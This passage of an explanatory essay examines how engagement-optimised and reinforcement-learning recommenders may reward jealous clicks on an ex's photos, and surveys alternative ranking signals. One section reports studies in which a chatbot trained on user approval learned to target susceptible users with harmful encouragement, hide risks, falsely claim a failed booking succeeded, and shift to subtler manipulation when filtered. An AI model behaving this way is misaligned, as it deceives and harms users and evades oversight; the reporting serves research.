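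A real platform can't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how a new recommender would change those users. The model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the performance of the unpenalised one.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, but that not all real settings will be like this. They add that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence happens in practice.

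Their measures would also need careful use after a breakup. Someone newly single may start out preoccupied with an ex, so penalizing shifts away from starting preferences would penalize recovery. The comparison with a random feed should work better, if people would get over the ex without a recommender's help.

### What platforms have published

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning exist outside simulations. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that YouTube's researchers trained to choose among millions of videos to increase each user's cumulative reward, based on signals such as clicks and watch time.

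The new recommender learned mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each record by how much more or less often the new recommender would make the same choice. If the earlier recommenders showed a video 1% of the time in some situation and the new one would show it 2% of the time, the record counted double.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists results from YouTube's live tests, including a 0.85% rise in viewing time alongside a 0.16% fall in the number of videos viewed. But each test compared one version of the reinforcement learning system with the previous one, so these figures don't show what a longer horizon adds.

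A later experiment on YouTube, which had around a billion users, comes closer. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on the home page, where the existing system ranked videos partly by expected immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that part of the score with expected engagement over a limited number of days, which is the same change as raising $\gamma$ in the two-photo example.

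Much of the recent published work comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to improve retention directly. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) estimates the long-run value of a viewer's relationship with a creator. When Kuaishou tested this second system on a fifth of its short-video users in late 2024, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

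The paper says that even a 0.02% gain in retention means millions of additional users, which can't be right, since 0.02% of a billion people is 200,000. That is still a lot of people, and the effect may also be concentrated. A 0.02% rise overall could be a 1% rise among 2% of users and no change for anyone else.

A system can use reinforcement learning without planning ahead. Kuaishou's OneRec, which generates recommendations directly, is trained partly by reinforcement learning that rewards recommendations according to a learned preference score. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), adding this reward raised watch time by 0.21% in the main app and 0.71% in a lighter version. But Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) that OneRec learns to match the model that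 supplies the scores rather than to increase long-term reward.

A company can also favour posts for their later effects without calling the method reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest's researchers derive rewards from what users do after a recommendation, and track daily, weekly and monthly active users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), an earlier Pinterest project, modelled whether people would return to things they had saved, and reported a 0.1% rise in active users.

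These systems mostly recommend videos, live streams or pins from people the user has never met. None of the papers describes a feed of friends' posts, which is where an ex usually appears. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's reinforcement learning software as a sign that social networks have begun using the method, but that software can serve many purposes. On the published evidence, a long-horizon system seems more likely to affect how many breakup videos someone sees than where an ex's own photo appears.

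### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

There is also evidence from language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval, equivalent to a thumbs up or down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to behave safely.

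In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged it. The researchers made only 2% of users susceptible, and the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from clues in their descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

Another setting had two steps, like the choice between the two photos. A user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then either went ahead or didn't, and rated the rest of the conversation. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

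Attempts to fix the behaviour had mixed results. In one case, the chatbot had learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking tool failed. After the researchers used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot mostly stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often changed little, because the harmful replies appeared only in particular situations.

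None of this involved real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That result supports the general mechanism, though in a milder setting.

A chatbot also has more freedom than a feed, because it can write whatever will work on a particular user, while a feed can only choose among posts that other people have made. And the chatbot mostly found people who were already susceptible and told them what they wanted to hear. An ordinary engagement-ranked feed could do the equivalent by learning who stops to look at pictures of an ex.

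### Is there room for such a strategy in a real feed?

A sceptic could say that these simulations overstate what the algorithms can do in practice. Real systems optimise only for the near term, their data are very noisy, and engineers retrain them too often for any long-term strategy to last.

Good evidence supports the point about short horizons. In live tests of a short-video app, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) found that a discount factor of 0.95 was best for watch time and zero was best for interactions. If each step is one video, a factor of 0.95 gives engagement 20 videos later 36% of full weight, and engagement 100 videos later 0.6%. With 20-second videos, engagement more than half an hour away has almost no weight, so the system could learn to keep someone scrolling tonight but not to bring them back tomorrow. Williams and colleagues also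 found that training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced little more harm than training over one or two.

But YouTube's home page test counted engagement over days, and Kuaishou and Pinterest now measure return visits. The population-based experiments also show that even when each model is short-sighted, the overall process may not be if someone chooses between the models by their later results.

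Noise makes it hard to learn how one person responds to a photo. Suppose a user opens an app ten times on an average day, with a standard deviation of five, and seeing a photo of an ex adds 0.1 visits the next day. By a common statistical rule of thumb, detecting that difference takes about $16 \times (5/0.1)^2 = 40{,}000$ days with the photo and as many without it, which is more than two centuries in total.

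A platform with hundreds of millions of users could collect the same number of observations in a day. Noise is therefore a much stronger argument against the system learning a strategy for one particular heartbroken user than against it learning a general rule, such as "show people the accounts they look up often but never like". To learn such a rule, the system would have to represent some such group, which is the bigger claim about what ranking models have learned. Matveev and colleagues still list extremely sparse feedback and uncertainty about what to reward among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in recommenders. Their own music recommender has shown gains only on past data and simulated responses.

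Frequent retraining would disrupt some strategies for changing users, but not all of them. YouTube's system collected new data every several hours, and by the time one version had unsettled a user, another might be choosing the posts. That would disrupt a strategy like the one in the political simulation, where the recommender has to show opposing posts first and agreeable ones later. Showing an ex's photo needs no follow-up, because the user comes back to check regardless of which version is running. Each new version can also learn this strategy again from the same kind of record.

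YouTube's correction for old data has a similar bias. To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the old and new policies in the current recommendation, but not in later ones. The system therefore credits a video with what followed under older policies, so it can learn effects that happen whatever is recommended next more easily than elaborate plans.

### What evidence would decide it

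The three terms that Krueger and colleagues use for incentives suggest what to look for on a live platform.

Facebook could have run the click test by switching off its filter for exes for a random group of users. If it had also counted visits over the following weeks, the test would have shown whether the incentive exists. If people who saw their exes had come back no more often than the rest, a long-horizon system would have had nothing to exploit.

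Whether training reveals the incentive to change users depends on three things the company already knows: what it rewards, how far ahead the reward extends, and which results decide whether a new version of the feed goes live.

The hardest part is showing that the recommender is optimising for a change in its users. The company could train a copy with $\gamma$ set to zero, so that it counts only immediate engagement, and compare the two rankings for the same user at the same moment. This approximates Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition. If both versions put the ex's photo first, ordinary prediction is enough to explain it. If only the original does, and the photo scores worse on immediate engagement than the posts below it, the photo is ranked first because of its later effects. People also return for good reasons, so the company could then survey those users to find out whether they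 come back because they are jealous or upset.

No platform appears to have published a comparison like this for exes, and outside researchers can't make one without access to the model and its training data.

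## Which measures would stop rewarding the jealous click?

A platform can stop rewarding clicks on an ex without finding out why people make them, by scoring posts on something else. The four invented posts from earlier would rank like this under five different measures:

| Measure | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Ex (0.40) | Angry post (0.20) | Friend (0.15) | News (0.12) |
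| Viewing time | Ex (25 s) | News (20 s) | Angry post (15 s) | Friend (6 s) |
| Likes | Friend (0.30) | Angry post (0.08) | News (0.05) | Ex (0.01) |
| Clicks, likes and comments, with comments worth five times as much | Angry post (0.88) | Friend (0.70) | Ex (0.51) | News (0.27) |
| User would say it was worth seeing | Friend (0.70) | News (0.60) | Angry post (0.35) | Ex (0.15) |

Ranking by clicks and viewing time puts the ex's photo first. The friend's photo comes first when the feed ranks by likes or by whether a post is worth seeing, and the angry post comes first when comments count for more.

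Each measure has a flaw. Ranking by likes puts the local news third because few people "like" a story about a road closure, even if they're glad they read it. Ranking by viewing time puts the friend's photo last because it takes only six seconds to enjoy. The bottom row looks right only because the example supplies the user's opinion, which a real platform has to guess.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) brings together much of the public evidence on alternatives to engagement signals. The review followed a day-long workshop with 18 people. Some of its claims are based mostly on what unnamed platforms reported about their own tests, so outsiders can't check them.

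### From clicks to watch time

The smallest change is to reward a deeper kind of engagement than the click, such as watch time. In 2011, YouTube noticed that people often clicked on videos they didn't really watch. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might open several videos that turned out to be fans talking in their bedrooms, and each of those clicks counted as a success. In 2012, YouTube added watch time to its ranking, so a few seconds of a fan's video counted for much less than 20 minutes of highlights.

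Views immediately dropped by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues say that retention later rose, but the YouTube post they cite gives no figure for it, so the public evidence is better for the drop in views than for the rise in retention.

According to YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, some creators tried to adapt by making their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither change would necessarily help, because it was optimising for how much a video contributed to a longer session on the site. But sessions can also grow longer because a feed is harder to stop using, as in the potato-chip model.

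Ranking by watch time discourages clickbait because people quickly leave a disappointing video. But they may linger on a photo of an ex, which is why the photo also scores highest on viewing time in the example.

Participants in the 2024 workshop thought that actions that take more effort or intent, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, were generally better signs that someone would keep using a platform. Giving these actions more weight would probably lower the ex's photo in the feed, but it could also raise the angry post, as Facebook found when it gave comments 30 points each.

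### Waiting for the long-run result

If companies care most about retention, they could try to reward it directly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can "maximise" something at four different levels:

| Level | What the company might measure |
|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily active users |
| Team goal | Difference over 6–12 months from a group without the new features |
| Decision to launch a change | Difference in a test lasting one or two weeks |
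| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks, likes and so on for each post |

A chief executive can sincerely care about the top row while engineers make most of their decisions using the bottom two.

In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts. The most important changes were to the penalties for clickbait and for links to ad-filled pages. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that relied on a two-week test would probably have dropped the penalties.

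YouTube saw a faster reversal when it lowered the rank of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had more than recovered.

Long tests are expensive, and a company can't run one for every possible set of weights. It could instead look for patterns in its existing data, but people who comment a lot may return more often because they already like the platform, not because commenting brings them back.

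Retention has its own failure, too, since people who keep coming back to check on an ex count as retained.

### Quality scores

The penalties in Facebook's experiment are examples of quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it. YouTube pays people to judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline", meaning close to breaking its rules, and uses their judgements to train models that rate the rest of the site's videos. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching the ones recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

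These scores can catch some attempts to game engagement. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mostly reposted material that had already drawn a lot of engagement elsewhere. Scoring copied posts as low quality makes this less profitable. However, someone has to decide what counts as quality, which is much more contentious for politics than for copied posts.

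A quality score does not stop a feed from rewarding jealous clicks on an ex's photos, because a holiday photo gets the same score whether the viewer is the ex's mother or a recent former partner.

### Asking people what was worth seeing

A survey can capture that difference because two people can give different answers about the same photo. Platforms also choose respondents at random, so the answers don't come only from people who click on everything, and creators can't easily collect favourable ones. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts.

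YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Because most people never answer, YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks it against answers it kept out of the training data. In 2025, Search Engine Journal reported that YouTube still considered satisfaction surveys alongside clicks and watch time.

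Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos. Each day, Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate from one to five how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It then trains a small model on the answers, using the main ranking system's engagement predictions as inputs. The system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low predicted match.

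When Meta's previous method classified a video as a match, it was right 48.3% of the time. The new model is right 63.2% of the time and finds 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Meta also says that retention improved, but not by how much. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence that using survey answers helps retention, although several platforms told them privately that it does. Meta's account is an improvement on that, but the company is reporting on its own product.

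A bigger problem is the question Meta asks. Someone who split up with their partner on Monday may truthfully say on Thursday that a breakup video matches their interests extremely well. If Meta asked instead whether they were glad they saw it, they might say no.

Small changes in wording also affect people's answers. Workshop participants said people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also found that most ratings on a five-point scale were fours and fives, which may be why YouTube once offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

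Predicting the answers is hard. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Even so, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days when Facebook started using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to help rank political posts in 2020.

More recent trials suggest that companies can use surveys without losing business. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes EASQ, which trains a short-video feed on questionnaire answers. In a week-long test, retention, watch time and questionnaire scores all rose. The paper concludes that these gains reflect "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that.

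*DrEM* (2026) describes a way to make ranking less sensitive to errors in predictions of what users want. When its developers added it to EASQ, a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.020% and time in the app by 0.124%. Increases that small are worth money to a very large platform, but they are very little evidence that users were better off.

### Do people dislike what provokes them?

Surveys would reduce provocative content only if people said they didn't want it. Tom Cunningham, the 2024 review's first author, is doubtful. He has summarised how five properties of posts tend to vary together. A plus means that posts with more of one property usually have more of the other:

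| | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | + | + | 0 | + |
| Engagement | | − | + | + |
| Quality | | | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | | | | + |

"Retention" here means how much seeing a post adds to someone's long-run use of the platform. "Sensitivity" covers content such as nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics, and "preference" is what users say in surveys.

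The plus in the bottom row is a reason not to expect too much from surveys. Cunningham says platforms have often been disappointed to find that users approve of content the company considers sensitive, and that people often rate misinformation as "informative" or "worth my time". YouTube similarly says that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and it overrides their judgment.

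Companies sometimes look for questions that give the answers they want. According to former employees, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. This may be a sensible way to find misinformation, but it's not quite the same as letting users decide.

The signs in the table are Cunningham's judgement, based on his experience and on public and leaked studies, so they may not hold on every platform. For example, he gives sensitivity and retention a zero, but also says reducing sensitive content often hurts retention. In the 2023 Twitter audit, choosing tweets by stated preference removed most of the anger that engagement ranking had added.

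The minus between engagement and quality has a less obvious consequence. If every property is on a standard scale, the best estimate of a post's effect on retention is

$$\frac{(\rho_e-\gamma\rho_q)\,e+(\rho_q-\gamma\rho_e)\,q}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $e$ and $q$ are its engagement and quality scores, $\rho_e$ and $\rho_q$ are their correlations with retention, and $\gamma$ is their correlation with each other. Suppose $\rho_e$ is 0.4 and $\rho_q$ is 0.1. If engagement and quality are unrelated, quality should get a weight of 0.10. If their correlation is −0.3, its weight should be 0.24. A quality score therefore deserves more weight when it tends to disagree with engagement, because it catches the posts that engagement overrates.

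Surveys may be more promising for photos of exes than for partisan politics. Many people enjoy angry posts about their political opponents and will say so, but fewer are likely to say they enjoyed seeing an ex with someone new, even if they looked at the photo for half a minute.

### How much should each signal count?

A platform that collects clicks, likes and survey answers still has to choose how much weight to give each. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) study this choice with a model in which two producers compete for the attention of one user, who values one producer's item more than the other's.

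They call an action value-faithful if the user is more likely to take it on the item they value more. The size of that difference is $VF_j$ for action $j$. Predictions of the action also contain errors, with variance $\sigma_j^2$. The weights most likely to put the better item first are proportional to

$$\frac{VF_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

With invented numbers, that gives:

| Signal | Value-faithfulness | Variance of prediction | Ratio | Share of total weight |
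|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Like | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Survey answer | 0.6 | 12 | 0.05 | 17% |

The survey answer is the best guide to what the user values, but it gets the least weight because the platform has too few answers to predict it well. If engineers improved the predictions until the variance fell to 3, the survey answer's share of the weight would rise to 44%, the largest of the three. Collecting more answers can therefore help as much as finding a better question.

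In the four-post example, the user values the friend's photo more than the ex's but is less likely to click on it (0.15 versus 0.40). For that pair, the model would reward not clicking. A platform could hardly do this across the whole feed, because a click is a reasonably good sign on most posts.

Producers in the model can also put effort into attracting an action, for example by writing a clickbait headline. Both producers put in the same effort, so the ranking doesn't change and the effort is wasted. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easily producers can game each action. But this holds only because gaming in the model never changes what an item is worth to the user. BuzzFeed staff said Facebook's weights pushed them to make worse content, and that effect would give a platform another reason to prefer signals that are hard to game.

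Milli and colleagues also tried their formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017. They assumed that a "love" reaction meant the user valued the link, and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". They used weights from one month to rank the next month's links. The top-ranked links contained less misinformation and came from better websites than those chosen by Facebook's weights at the time, or by weights that ignored prediction errors. No users saw these rankings, though, and the researchers chose "love" as the measure of value for illustration.

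### Approval from both sides

A platform could instead reward posts that please people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes the simplest version, which scores each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. If 95% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans approve of a post, it scores 25. A post approved by 55% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans scores 50 and ranks higher, although its average approval is lower.

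X uses a related method for Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. Roughly, X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it helpful. One side can't get a note shown by voting together, but it could try to create accounts that seem to belong to the other side.

Facebook found in 2020 that comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be more respectful than those that attracted a uniform one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of related ideas. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, its 9,386 participants either kept their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or got one of five alternatives through a browser extension.

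Across the five alternatives combined, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so any loss to the platforms was small. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't detectably change.

One of the five feeds, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging. It was the closest to the scoring method above, but by itself it didn't have a statistically significant effect on polarisation. Two other feeds did, one that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower, and one that added news from credible sources. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if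 a platform adopted such a feed, because creators would adapt to it and the feed would also reach mobile apps, which the extension couldn't.

None of this would help with an ex's engagement announcement, which people of all political views may happily congratulate.

### Buttons, defaults and the law

Many platforms have a button that lets users mark what they don't want to see. Facebook added "Not Interested" to its short videos in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). In one audit, TikTok's version removed nearly all the unwanted cooking videos.

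The trouble with relying on negative feedback is that few people give it. Most platforms at a 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. On Facebook, people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

Defaults make a big difference. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid them by default and let people turn them back on, 35% left them hidden. Many people don't seem to have a strong view either way, so it's hard to treat leaving a setting unused as consent to everything in the feed.

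People rarely press the buttons for hiding or reporting a post, but the presses can also improve the feeds of people who never use them. Facebook trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as tapping the X in the corner of a post, and used it to predict which posts other people would dislike. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Organised groups can abuse such a system by reporting or hiding posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

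A more general control would let people choose the values their feed promotes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested this by reordering posts from participants' own Twitter feeds and showing the results beside Twitter's usual ranking. Such a control might calm an argumentative feed, but it could still rank an ex's engagement photo very high for someone who chose "love" or "loyalty".

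Some laws now give users a choice of feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict traits such as a person's interests. Platforms must also explain the main factors in their rankings, and the largest must assess and reduce serious risks to users' well-being. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) restricts "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules.

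These laws mostly regulate which data a feed may use, or require platforms to manage risks, rather than specifying what a feed should maximise. A platform could stop profiling users and rank posts by total clicks, which would still reward provocative posts. It could also offer a chronological feed, which would still show an ex's new photos to anyone who follows the ex.

### One person's ex

Even a good average measure can hide harm to a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users recently went through a breakup, and a feed change lowers their well-being by half a standard deviation. The average across all users falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a company could easily miss the harm.

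A platform could measure exposure to breakup videos separately for the users who see the most of them. YouTube researchers have taken a similar approach to "unhealthy" content, and have worked to reduce it for the 5% of users who see the most of it instead of for the average viewer.

Excluding a particular ex from a feed by rule is simpler than improving the ranking score. Facebook excluded declared exes from its photo box in 2010 and from News Feed memories by 2016, regardless of the engagement they might have brought. In the four-post example, removing the ex's photo solves that problem immediately, but a feed ranked by clicks would then put the angry post first, because the rule blocks only one kind of post for one person and doesn't change the incentive.

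It also shouldn't cover everything that hurts. *Designing for the Bittersweet* (Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker, 2022) reports interviews with 20 Americans who had recently seen something sensitive in Facebook's Memories. One of them, Jeremy, saw an old photo of his late father while struggling as a parent himself. He cried that night, but he also found the experience beautiful and uplifting. A system that removed every photo likely to make someone cry would have kept him from seeing it.

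Most participants wanted to see such "bittersweet" memories at least some of the time. Memories of exes and estranged relatives were the main exception, often because hurt or betrayal had spoiled them. Only five of the interviews concerned a divorce or breakup, and one of the researchers worked at Meta, so the study is better evidence of how feelings vary than of how many people want to avoid their exes.

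It also shows how badly engagement can misrepresent those feelings. Scarlett, who had divorced a year earlier, shared a memory of her ex-husband because she was annoyed with Facebook for showing it. "It's 8:00 in the morning and I don't want to see this," she said. Her friends left laughing reactions. The platform would have recorded a share and several reactions, which normally count in a post's favour.

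None of the 20 participants knew about Facebook's setting for excluding particular people and dates. People could delete the photos, but some kept pictures of an ex to show their children later.

Lustig and colleagues suggest offering the exclusion setting when someone deletes a memory that Facebook has just shown them. They also suggest keeping sensitive memories in a separate place, like a photo album that people open when they feel ready. Some participants would have preferred not to see such memories first thing in the morning or at work. A platform could delay them, but it would delay some welcome memories too, and it would have to watch people more closely to work out their mood or whereabouts.

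Another suggestion is to tell people why the system chose a memory and ask whether that reason makes sense, instead of asking them to rate a photo that has just upset them. A user could then say that getting lots of likes in 2019 is a bad reason to show them their wedding photo, without saying they never want to see it again.
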